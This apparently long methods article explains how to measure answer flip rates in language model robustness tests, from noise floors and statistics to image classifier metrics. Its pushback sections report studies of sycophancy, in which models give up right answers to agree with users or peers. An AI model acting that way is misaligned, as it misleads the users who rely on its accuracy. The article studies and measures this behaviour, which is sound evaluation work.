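When a model's top answer is only slightly more probable than the next, its answer can change even if the question stays the same. If typos flip 15% of a model's right answers, a tester needs to know how many would have flipped if the model had answered the original questions again. This rate, called the noise floor, is zero in some tests and accounts for nearly all the flips in others.

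### Why the same input can give different answers

The most common cause of flips between identical runs is the deliberate randomness that the temperature setting controls. At temperature 1, a model that gives option A a 60% probability and option B 40% picks A on about six runs in ten.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should never change, but sometimes it does. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one is picked, and one changed token early in a long answer can change everything after it.

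Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured several of these sources separately in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They gave 2,400 questions to two models that pick one option from a fixed list, then restarted the server, switched software, changed how many questions the server processed together, or swapped one low-level routine for another. Each change flipped between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. Restarting the program llama.cpp flipped no decisions, while restarting another, vLLM, flipped up to 22 when it ran 4-bit versions of the models.

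A single rerun may give a poor estimate of how many answers flip when nothing is changed. When Blagojevich and Sunderland compared three copies of the larger model's 4-bit version in pairs, the number of differing decisions ranged from 4 to 22.

The flips that occur when nothing is changed matter most when the effect under study is small. Compressing the smaller model to 8 bits in llama.cpp flipped 21 decisions, and restarting its 4-bit version in vLLM flipped 20. Compressing the smaller model to 4 bits flipped 139, far more than any restart.

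Some systems have no measurable baseline flip rate. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran a small decision model at full precision with different batch sizes and the questions reordered, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

### The flip rate expected from noise alone

Let p be a model's chance of getting a particular question right on any one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that the model is right on one run and wrong on the next is p(1 − p). Averaging over the questions, and dividing by the share of questions first answered correctly, gives the conditional flip rate to expect when the tester changes nothing:

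noise floor = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

where E means the average over all questions.

Suppose a model is always right on 50 of 100 questions and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 50. On average, its first run gets 50 + 30 = 80 right. If it runs again, on average it gets 12 of those 30 wrong (40%) and 12 of the 20 it first missed right (60%). Accuracy stays at 80%, while the conditional flip rate is 12/80, or 15%.

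Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When cases are selected for a good result, their next result tends to be worse, because some of them were lucky. The model's average chance of repeating the 80 right answers is 85%, not 100%, because 30 of them were on questions it could easily have failed. The 20 wrong answers were unlucky to the same extent, so they tend to improve. The conditional flip rate covers only the right answers, so it includes the decline but not the improvement.

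The average of p is accuracy A, and the average of p² is A² plus the variance of p, so the formula can also be written as

noise floor = 1 − A − Var(p)/A

The floor is zero if the model is always right or always wrong on each question. At a given accuracy A, it reaches its maximum of 1 − A when the model is equally likely to get every question right. The floor can therefore be at most 5% for a model with 95% accuracy, but up to 40% for one with 60% accuracy. Noise can make a weaker model look more fragile even if neither model reacts to the perturbation. This bias is the opposite of the selection effect in the previous section, which makes weak models look more robust.

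The floor also rises when a tester counts a question as flipped if any of several versions fails. With k reruns, the expected share of right answers that flip at least once is 1 − E[pᵏ⁺¹]/E[p]. In the example, this share is about 35% with five reruns, compared with 15% with one.

### Flips from guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40. It gets 10 of the guesses right, so its accuracy is 70%. If it guesses again on those 40, on average it loses 7.5 of the 10 it got right and gains 7.5 of the 30 it got wrong. Accuracy is still 70%, but 7.5 of the 70 right answers (10.7%) flipped to wrong. These were all guesses, so the model has lost no knowledge.

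Guessing could explain many of the 8 harmful flips and 5 repairs in the running example. If the questions have four options, a model that reliably answered about 73 correctly and guessed the rest would also score 80%. Guessing again would produce 5 harmful flips and 5 repairs on average, which would account for all the repairs and 5 of the 8 harmful flips.

Rerunning the model at temperature zero may not reveal guessing, because the model usually repeats the same guess when the text is unchanged. The measured floor is then close to zero, but a typo can still change the guess and produce the full 10.7% flip rate. The typos do cause those flips, which matter to users who make typos. But the flips are weak evidence that typos stop the model from understanding the question, since any other small edit might have had the same effect.

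Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found evidence for this view. Which change they made, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on performance, and they conclude that perturbations act largely as arbitrary noise. To learn whether typos are especially harmful, a tester could compare them with another trivial edit as well as with a rerun of the unchanged prompt.

### Comparing a perturbation with a rerun

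The basic remedy is to treat the rerun as a control group:

1. Run the original questions and note which ones the model gets right.
2. Run the original questions again, and run the perturbed questions with the same settings and the same number of calls.
3. Among the questions noted in step 1, count the wrong answers in both new sets.
4. Subtract the rerun's flip rate from the perturbation's.

Regression to the mean affects both new sets equally, because neither of them played any part in selecting the questions.

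Suppose a perturbation lowers the model's chance on the 50 uncertain questions from 60% to 50%. Of the 80 answers that were right at first, 15 now go wrong, a flip rate of 18.75%. The rerun's rate is 15%, so the perturbation accounts for only 3.75 points. In general, if q is the chance of a right answer after the perturbation, the excess is

excess flip rate = E[p(p − q)] / E[p]

This is the average fall in the chance of a right answer, with more weight on questions the model usually gets right. The performance drop rate, E[p − q]/E[p], needs no such correction because noise alone doesn't shift average accuracy. Here it is 5/80, or 6.25%, which is larger than the excess flip rate because the perturbation also turned fewer wrong answers into right ones than a rerun would have.

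Comparing flips on changed prompts with flips on unchanged ones requires the same number of calls for each, as Ok and colleagues show with three closed models on 535 MMLU questions. They asked each question with its options in four different orders, and asked it a second time in the original order.

| Model | Answers changed by repeating (%) | Answers changed by reordering (%) | Answers changed in at least one of four orders (%) |
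|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8 | 21.0 | 34.2 |

The last column, where gpt-6-luna's answers change on a third of the questions, overstates the effect of reordering the options because it compares four calls, while a repeat compares only two. With two calls in each comparison, reordering changed 4.2 percentage points more of its answers than repeating did. For the other two models, the difference was half a point or less and not distinguishable from zero. Ok and colleagues therefore keep these models separate from their main results, which come from open models whose answers they could obtain without random sampling.

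*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tool-use tasks, which required calling the right software function with the right arguments. The study ran the tasks ten times at temperature zero, then tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the tools. Across the ten runs, only 1 task changed between pass and fail for Llama 3.1 8B, 3 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

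Chen and colleagues report that changing the prompt produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning it. That ratio compares single results under different prompts with whole-benchmark scores under reruns, and whole scores vary much less because individual changes average out. Their appendix also gives the rerun spread for single results. Since each result can only change by 1, 0 or −1 and the average change is small, squaring the spread gives roughly the share of results that differ between two runs:

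- For Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.1% of results differed between reruns and 2.7% between prompts.
- For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were about 1.2% and 3.4%.
- For Llama 3.3 70B, both figures were about 1.0%.

The prompt changes clearly affected the two other models, but for Llama 3.3 70B they did no more than a rerun.

### Which flips are repeatable?

Subtracting the noise floor corrects the average, but it doesn't show which questions the perturbation affected. Real effects can also cancel out. If the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to 90% on one question and falls from 60% to 30% on another, the excess flip rate across the two is zero.

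To find such cases, a tester has to run every version of each question several times and look for questions the model usually gets right in one version and usually gets wrong in another. Thomas and Thomas used a rule of this kind, counting a flip only if the model got a rewording right in at most a quarter of eight runs. Suppose rewording has no effect on a question and the model always has a 60% chance of getting it right. It fails a single run 40% of the time, but gets two or fewer of eight runs right only 5% of the time. With six rewordings, the chance of at least one false flip is 95% if each is run once and about 26% under the eight-run rule.

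Testers who look for the worst-affected questions also need separate runs for picking them and for measuring their losses, as in the irrelevant-text study.

Calculating two quantities from the same runs can also distort the correlation between them. Using separate runs, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change. Using the same runs for both gave 0.66, because the same random variation made a question look both uncertain and strongly affected.

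### A bootstrap correction and its limits

Zhang and colleagues' instability score is an average of absolute changes, so they could not simply count flips on a rerun. Even with no real effect, estimates differ slightly between sets of 20 runs, and because the score uses absolute values, every difference adds to the apparent instability.

They estimated this noise with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the data already collected. For each question, they drew with replacement from the 20 answers to the original text to create a mock baseline of 20 answers and ten mock "irrelevant text" groups of two answers each, matching the design of the real experiment. They then calculated instability as if the ten groups had received irrelevant text. The average over 1,000 such mock experiments is the noise floor, which they subtracted from the measured instability.

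On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.5 had a measured instability of 4.6 points and a floor of 2.2, so about half of its apparent instability was noise. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b had a measured instability of 6.6 and a floor of 5.3. Mistral-Large-3 had a measured instability of 10.2 on MMLU-Pro and a floor of 1.8, so most of its instability was real.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a noise correction rather than an unbiased estimate. Noise raises the average absolute change when the real change is near zero, but hardly at all when the real change is large. If the true chance of a right answer falls by 50 points, the measured fall might sometimes be 45 and sometimes 55, which still averages 50. The method still subtracts noise for that question, so it tends to understate large effects.

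The same problem arises for the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions. For all eight models on MMLU-Pro, using separate runs to pick the questions and to measure the loss on them gave a higher figure than subtracting a floor did (12.0 points instead of 10.0 for gpt-5.5). Even the higher figure probably understates the loss on the true worst tenth, because a noisy ranking misses some of the questions that belong there.

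The bootstrap also can't reproduce noise that the original runs didn't show. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get that question right in all 20 runs about 36% of the time, and every answer the bootstrap draws for it will then be correct.

### When the judge changes its mind

Testers often use another language model to mark free-text answers. If that model marks the same answer right on one occasion and wrong on another, the model being tested appears to have flipped.

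Models used as judges can be quite inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times which answer in each of 29 pairs was better. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. Two runs disagree with each other more often than that. If 14% of the verdicts on a pair go against the majority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time.

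Several features of the test raised the rate. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality and ran the judges at temperature 1. The order of the answers in each pair also varied at random, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on thousands of comparisons, with the order fixed and the temperature at zero. Two runs disagreed on anywhere from 0.13% of verdicts, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, to 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5%. Its verdict varied across the ten runs on 12.5–13.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, which may have reused some stored answers,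 so the true rates could be higher.

Most of these reversals canceled out in the overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same top five of ten models in every rerun on both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and on one benchmark its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Checking an answer against a known solution is usually easier than choosing between two good answers, so a judge's noise floor in a robustness test should be lower than these figures. A tester can measure it by having the judge mark the same set of answers twice. If the floor is high, taking the majority of several verdicts helps, although in Yagubyan's data it took an average of 11 votes to match the 50-vote majority with 95% probability.

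### How precise is a measured flip rate?

Even if the model is deterministic, its flip rate depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The right statistical method depends on whether the tester is asking about accuracy or flips.

McNemar's test still works for a change in accuracy when a model answers with some randomness. On average, reruns change as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so regression to the mean doesn't mislead the test. In the noise example above, 12 answers changed each way, so the test shows no significant difference.

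When few answers change, an exact version of the test treats each changed answer as a fair coin toss. In the running example, 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5 about 58% of the time. The split would have to be at least as uneven as 11 to 2 to be significant at the 5% level.

For a flip rate, the tester needs a confidence interval. A good choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when the rate is close to zero. For a flip rate f among n right answers, its limits are

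(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 25 of 500 right answers flip, the rate is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%. The n here is the number of right answers, not the number of questions, so weak models have wider intervals on the same test.

Finding no flips doesn't prove the rate is zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland used an exact interval for such cases. With 0 flips in 2,400 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

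None of these intervals accounts for the noise floor. To test whether a perturbation flips more answers than a rerun, the tester can draw questions at random with replacement, calculate both flip rates on the drawn set, and subtract one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Blagojevich and Sunderland used this method to check their prediction that compressing the smaller model to 8 bits in vLLM would flip no more decisions than a restart. The prediction was wrong, as compression flipped 2.12 percentage points more, with an interval of 1.54 to 2.71.

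The draw has to take whole questions, each with all its versions and runs, because answers to the same question tend to be wrong together. Suppose a test has 500 questions that the model first got right, each with ten rewordings, and 250 of the 5,000 new answers are wrong. Treating all 5,000 as independent gives an interval of 4.4% to 5.6%. But if the 250 errors come from all ten rewordings of 25 questions, the test contains no more information than 25 flips among 500, and the interval should again be about 3.4% to 7.3%.

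Extra runs therefore can't replace extra questions. Ayyagari separated the two sources of uncertainty in Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of ten models. With one verdict per question, the judge's inconsistency alone made 3 of the 9 pairs of neighboring models impossible to tell apart. The limited number of questions did so for 6 pairs, both alone and combined with the inconsistency, so even a perfectly consistent judge would have left most neighboring ranks uncertain.

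## When a user disputes an answer, does a low flip rate show robustness?

In a pushback test, a model answers a question, a user disputes the answer, and the model answers the same question again. Testers use this to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

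Studies often report the conditional flip rate as their main figure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on changes from right to wrong, on the grounds that a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses a benchmark that checks whether a model reverses a right answer when the user doubts it.

A model that repeats its first answer whatever the user says has a conditional flip rate of zero, which is a perfect score. Its recovery rate is also zero, so users can't correct its mistakes. Rewording a question or adding typos arguably gives the model no reason to change its answer, but an objection sometimes does. A low flip rate can therefore come from judging objections well or from ignoring them.

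### Arguments for a wrong option

"Who Flips?", by Nikeghbal and colleagues, measures only changes from right answers to wrong ones. The experiment was designed to separate the effect of an argument from the social pressure of a user saying "you're wrong". The experimenters first told a model to write an argument of 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, they showed it the argument, with a note that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again. They used 2,052 questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU, with temperature at zero and reasoning turned off.

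| Model | Flip rate, anonymous argument (%) | Flip rate, argument presented as the model's own (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. The length of the argument made little difference overall, although the two smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 points more often with ten sentences than with one. Averaged over the models, flip rates ranged by subject from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, perhaps because a model can check a calculation more easily than an argument about ethics.

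The experimenters also showed each model arguments that the other models had written. The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument for only 12.0%. For each question, they then picked the argument that had flipped the most models, which raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. They picked and tested these arguments on the same seven models, so the gain would probably be smaller on a new model.

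Nikeghbal and colleagues state that they did not test whether an argument for the right option can correct a model that starts with a wrong answer. Their results therefore can't show whether Qwen3.5-35B weighs arguments well or mostly ignores them.

### Counting corrections as well as losses

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, measured flips in both directions. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to every answer, right or wrong, in four ways: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and a claim that everyone else disagreed. None of the objections named another answer.

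The table gives the results across all four objections. The accuracies after pushback are calculated from the published counts and rates, and a right answer that the model withdrew counts as wrong.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers replaced by wrong ones | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Right answers withdrawn without a replacement | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.5% | 14.0% |
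| Accuracy in the test set, before and after pushback | 82.4%, 49.0% | 82.8%, 42.7% |
| Accuracy at the level found in screening, before and after pushback | 46.6%, 33.1% | 56.0%, 33.4% |

The last two rows differ because the experimenters filled the test set mainly with questions that each model had already answered correctly. For Qwen at its screening accuracy of 46.6%, the accuracy identity gives 0.466 × 0.568 + 0.534 × 0.125, or 33.1%, after the dispute. The same loss and correction rates lower accuracy by 33 points in the test set but by only 14 points at the screening level, where the model has fewer right answers to lose. At a clean accuracy of about 22%, losses and corrections would balance. A tester can therefore change the drop in accuracy just by choosing different questions, which is a good reason to publish the two rates separately.

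Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that pushback destroys roughly three times as much truth as it recovers, but that figure compares the rate at which right answers are lost with the rate at which wrong ones are corrected. By count, Qwen lost 275 right answers in the test set and corrected 17 wrong ones, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The correction rates are also imprecise because they rest on only 34 questions per model.

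The paper acknowledges that changing a wrong answer to a right one is harder than the reverse, because a wrong answer can change and still be wrong. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. A correction rate below the flip rate is therefore not proof that the model defers to users more readily when its first answer is right.

Whether Qwen or Llama looks steadier depends on the user's objection and on how answers are scored. Under simple doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), Qwen replaced 49.7% of its right answers with wrong ones, compared with 37.8% for Llama. Under the emotional appeal, Qwen replaced 37.7% and Llama 52.4%. If withdrawn answers also count as lost, Llama's advantage under simple doubt disappears, because both models lose about 52% of their right answers.

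Marking replies by word search can hide many of these losses. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the right answer, Mars, so a program that searches for that word marks it correct. Aamir and Bin Adil compared this method with another language model's judgment of which answer each reply settled on, and found that the word search understated the flip rate by 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

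### What the user suggests

An objection that names an answer affects corrections very differently from one that only expresses doubt. Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 42 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly and 40 it had answered wrongly. When the user only expressed doubt, the model lost 18.5% of its right answers and corrected 12.1% of its wrong ones. It lost 43.5% of its right answers when the user also named a wrong answer, and corrected 77.8% of its wrong ones when the user also named the right answer.

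A model that copied every suggestion would have a correction rate of 100%, so the high rate isn't evidence of good judgment. It does show that the two small models' low correction rates depend partly on the objections, which gave no hint of the right answer. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two directions separately, because a combined rate depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

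### Steady or stubborn?

Several 2026 studies gave models wrong suggestions after right answers and right suggestions after wrong ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models the answers of six simulated peers, who all agreed. By flip rate alone, Gemma-2-9B is far more robust than Qwen2.5-7B. It gave up only 18.4% of its right answers when the peers were wrong, compared with 95.5% for Qwen. But when the peers were right, Gemma accepted a correction on only 5.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 98.2% for Qwen.

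Which of these models would end up more accurate depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose both models start at 60% accuracy, the peers always agree with each other, and they are right with probability p whatever the model answered. Suppose also that a model keeps a right answer when the peers confirm it, and stays wrong when the peers are wrong too. Its final accuracy is then

A(1 − (1 − p)F) + (1 − A)pR

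If the peers are right 90% of the time, Gemma's final accuracy is 61% and Qwen's is 90%. If they are right half the time, Gemma's is 55% and Qwen's is 51%. Because Qwen changes its answer more often, it ends up more accurate than Gemma once the peers are right more than about 55% of the time.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a suggested answer to questions from MMLU-Pro. The suggestion was wrong for the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly and right for the other half. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. But when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time.

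Shapira and colleagues object to judging a change by whether the new answer is correct. A model has no answer key, and good evidence can sometimes point to a wrong answer. A model that abandons a right answer because a usually reliable textbook contradicts it hasn't reasoned badly. On this view, neither the flip rate nor the recovery rate measures judgment directly. A tester also needs to vary the quality of the evidence and see whether the model responds to it.

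Methods for reducing sycophancy can lower the flip rate by making a model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods on 23 open models facing simulated peers. Reflection, the strongest previously published method, raised the share of right MMLU answers that models kept when the peers were wrong by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted when the peers were right by 15.3 points. The peers in this test always contradict the model and are right whenever it is wrong, so Reflection raises final accuracy only for a model whose initial accuracy is above about 66%.

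Having models work through the question before answering was the exception. On the MMLU subjects where they could reliably derive the answer, this raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. It did not raise both on very hard science questions or on factual recall, where the models were less able to check an answer themselves.

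Training a model to keep its right answers can also make it correct fewer wrong ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of right answers it gave up fell by 32.9 points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as a personal opinion. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced the share of right answers given up by 41.9 points and increased the share of wrong answers corrected by about 10.

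### Stated opinions and bare challenges

A flip rate also depends on how the user objects. Huang and Zhang tested this on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in about 760,000 controlled replays of short conversations. Each replay contained a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. A matched control left out only the user's line. They measured the effect of an objection as the share of answers that changed with the line minus the share that changed without it.

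Unlike a fresh run of the question, this control keeps the first answer in the conversation, which tends to make the model stick to that answer. The control separates the effect of the objection from the effect of asking again.

The main set consists of 240 short first-person accounts of an action, and the model had to call each action morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang do not treat any answer as the true one, so these results show how much the models' answers changed, not whether they improved. Some of the user's lines, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", stated the opposite opinion. Others, such as "I don't think your answer is right", challenged the answer without giving an alternative. The table shows the effects of these two lines on four of the models.

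| Model | Effect of the stated opinion (points) | Effect of the bare challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Huang and Zhang compared the rankings of ten models under three strengths of opinion and three strengths of challenge. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 between different opinions, 0.88 between different challenges, and −0.01 between an opinion and a challenge. A tester who used only stated opinions would find Sonnet 4.6 very steady and GPT-5-mini the least steady, while one who used only bare challenges would nearly reverse their positions.

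The separation between the two kinds of objection was somewhat smaller but still present on 80 new accounts with reworded lines. Its size also depends on how the model has to answer. When the final request was a yes-or-no question, the correlation between the two kinds rose to 0.65, or to 0.34 with a phrasing that avoids the models' growing tendency to say "no" under pressure. Ten models are few for a rank correlation, and the published intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of accounts but not from the choice of models.

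### When the first answer was unusual for the model

A model's first answer is not always the one it usually gives. Huang and Zhang asked for each moral judgment 21 times before the test. Suppose a model says "acceptable" 18 times and "wrong" 3 times, and the conversation happens to contain one of the "wrong" answers. If the model answered again with no memory of the conversation, it would change to "acceptable" 86% of the time through regression to the mean, without any objection from the user.

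In the experiment, having already given an answer made the models less likely to give a different one. Across nine models, fresh answers would have differed from these minority answers about 79% of the time, but without an objection the models changed only about 33% of them. The mildly worded opposing opinion raised the rate of change by 32 to 77 percentage points in nine of the ten models. Other user replies had similar effects, almost regardless of their content. Even when the user agreed with the minority answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna changed it about 39% of the time.

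Huang and Zhang conclude that when a model flips from a minority answer, it is mostly returning to its usual answer rather than deferring to the user. The objection does have an effect, since these increases in flips are measured against the matched control, but it seems mainly to make the model less likely to keep an answer it rarely gives. Conditional flip rates in other pushback tests can include the same effect, since the model reached some of the right answers they cover by luck.

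However, uncertainty doesn't explain all the changed answers. On its ten most evenly balanced accounts, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 92 percentage points more often with the opposing opinion than in the control. On accounts where it had given the same answer all 21 times, the difference was still 17.5 points. There were many more of these accounts, so they contributed about half or more of the total effect.

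### Arithmetic problems with a right answer

Huang and Zhang ran a separate test on six models, using problems where they could score each change of answer as right or wrong. Each problem describes a small program that repeatedly updates two numbers, and the model must determine whether one of them ends up above or below a given value. Their "truth effect" is how much more often an objection makes a model change a wrong answer than a right one. They average the results so that simple returns to the model's usual answer should cancel out.

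For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the truth effect was 51 points with the stated opinion and 65 with the bare challenge, so its changes mostly corrected errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was −16.5 points with the stated opinion, so Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Recalculation may explain the difference. Sonnet wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies without an objection, but in 70–91% under four of the six polite objections, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the right answer. When Haiku wrote no calculation under the stated opinion, it switched its answer 98% of the time. After a simple "Are you sure?", however, Haiku's truth effect was 17.5 points, so it gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

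Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer. On 21 problems, the experimenters replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with the correct one. When that answer included the full working, objections made the model abandon it only 4 to 6 percentage points more often than in the control, compared with 17 to 32 points when it included just the final value and conclusion. The experimenters then put an error into the working and carried it through to a wrong conclusion. The model corrected these answers less often than wrong answers without working, by 29 points under the bare challenge and 41 under "Are you sure?". On new problems, working again made the model less likely to correct wrong answers, but the evidence that it made the model less likely to abandon right ones was unclear.

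The two steadiest models on the moral accounts are missing from the arithmetic results. Claude Opus 5 hardly moved under either kind of objection, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answers only 2 times in 24,000. Opus 5 solved the arithmetic problems so reliably that too few uncertain cases remained, and the experimenters did not run GPT-6 Astra on those problems. The results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of Opus 5's steadiness is a general reluctance to change its answer. The moral accounts alone can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would accept a correction.

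## Do flip rates and accuracy rank models differently?

When two models differ widely in accuracy, the more accurate one usually flips less. But flip rates and accuracy often rank models differently when the models score within a few points of each other or can hardly do the task. In pushback tests, changing the wording of the objection can nearly reverse the order of the models. Rankings are more consistent in tests that use typos, rewordings or reordered options.

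### Three scores for image classifiers

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich scored the same image classifiers in three ways. The classifiers sort photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 1,000 categories. One of their two benchmarks damages the photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The other turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for instance by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time.

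Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so every score is divided by AlexNet's. For one kind of damage, let E(s) be the error rate at severity s. Then

corruption error = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s)

relative corruption error = Σ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

flip rate = share of frames on which the prediction changes / the same share for AlexNet

Corruption error corresponds to perturbed accuracy, relative corruption error to the accuracy drop, and the flip rate to the answer flip rate. The flip rate compares the model's answer on each frame with its answer on the previous frame, or on the clean photograph when the perturbation is noise. The table gives averages over all kinds of damage, as percentages of AlexNet's score. Lower is better in every column.

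| Network | Clean error (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

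Corruption error and flip rate rank the seven networks in the same order, except that ResNet-18 and VGG-19 change places. ResNet-18 makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but its predictions flip more often. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of perturbations. The flip benchmark shifts, rotates, tilts and rescales images, which the corruption benchmark does not. On those four perturbations, the average flip rate is 51 for VGG-19 and 67 for ResNet-18. On the other six, which are kinds of noise, blur and weather, the averages are nearly equal, at 77.3 for VGG-19 and 76.7 for ResNet-18.

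Relative corruption error ranks the models in an order almost unrelated to their order by flip rate (rank correlation 0.04). AlexNet, the least accurate network on clean images, comes first. The errors under Gaussian noise show why. The noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71% and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%. AlexNet looks slightly more robust because it loses 45 points and ResNet-50 loses 47. But AlexNet now gets only 11% of images right, compared with 29% for ResNet-50. Dividing each loss by clean accuracy puts ResNet-50 ahead, since it loses 62% of its accuracy and AlexNet loses 80%.

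Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative measure that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, but ResNet-50 was 42% better than AlexNet by flip rate. They did not adjust the flip rate for clean accuracy because they found no natural way to do so.

They also say that batch normalization, a technique that standardizes the signals inside a network, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. The claim about perturbations is based on a separate measure of reshuffling among the five most likely labels, which rose from 78.6 to 80.5. The flip rate for the single most likely label fell slightly.

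Changes in design or training sometimes improve one score but not the other. Two networks that process an image at several scales at once had corruption errors of 73.3 and 73.6, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50, but no noticeable advantage on the perturbation benchmark. Training ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for clean and noisy images lowered its flip rate from 58% to 57% but raised its corruption error. Larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, the largest of its family in the study, had a corruption error of 62.2 and a flip rate of 43.2.

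### Accurate language models flip less when options move

The broadest evidence of agreement between the two measures in language models comes from the option-order study by Ok and colleagues. They tested 41 checkpoints (released versions of models) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 12 benchmarks each, giving 446 checkpoint-benchmark pairs. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95.

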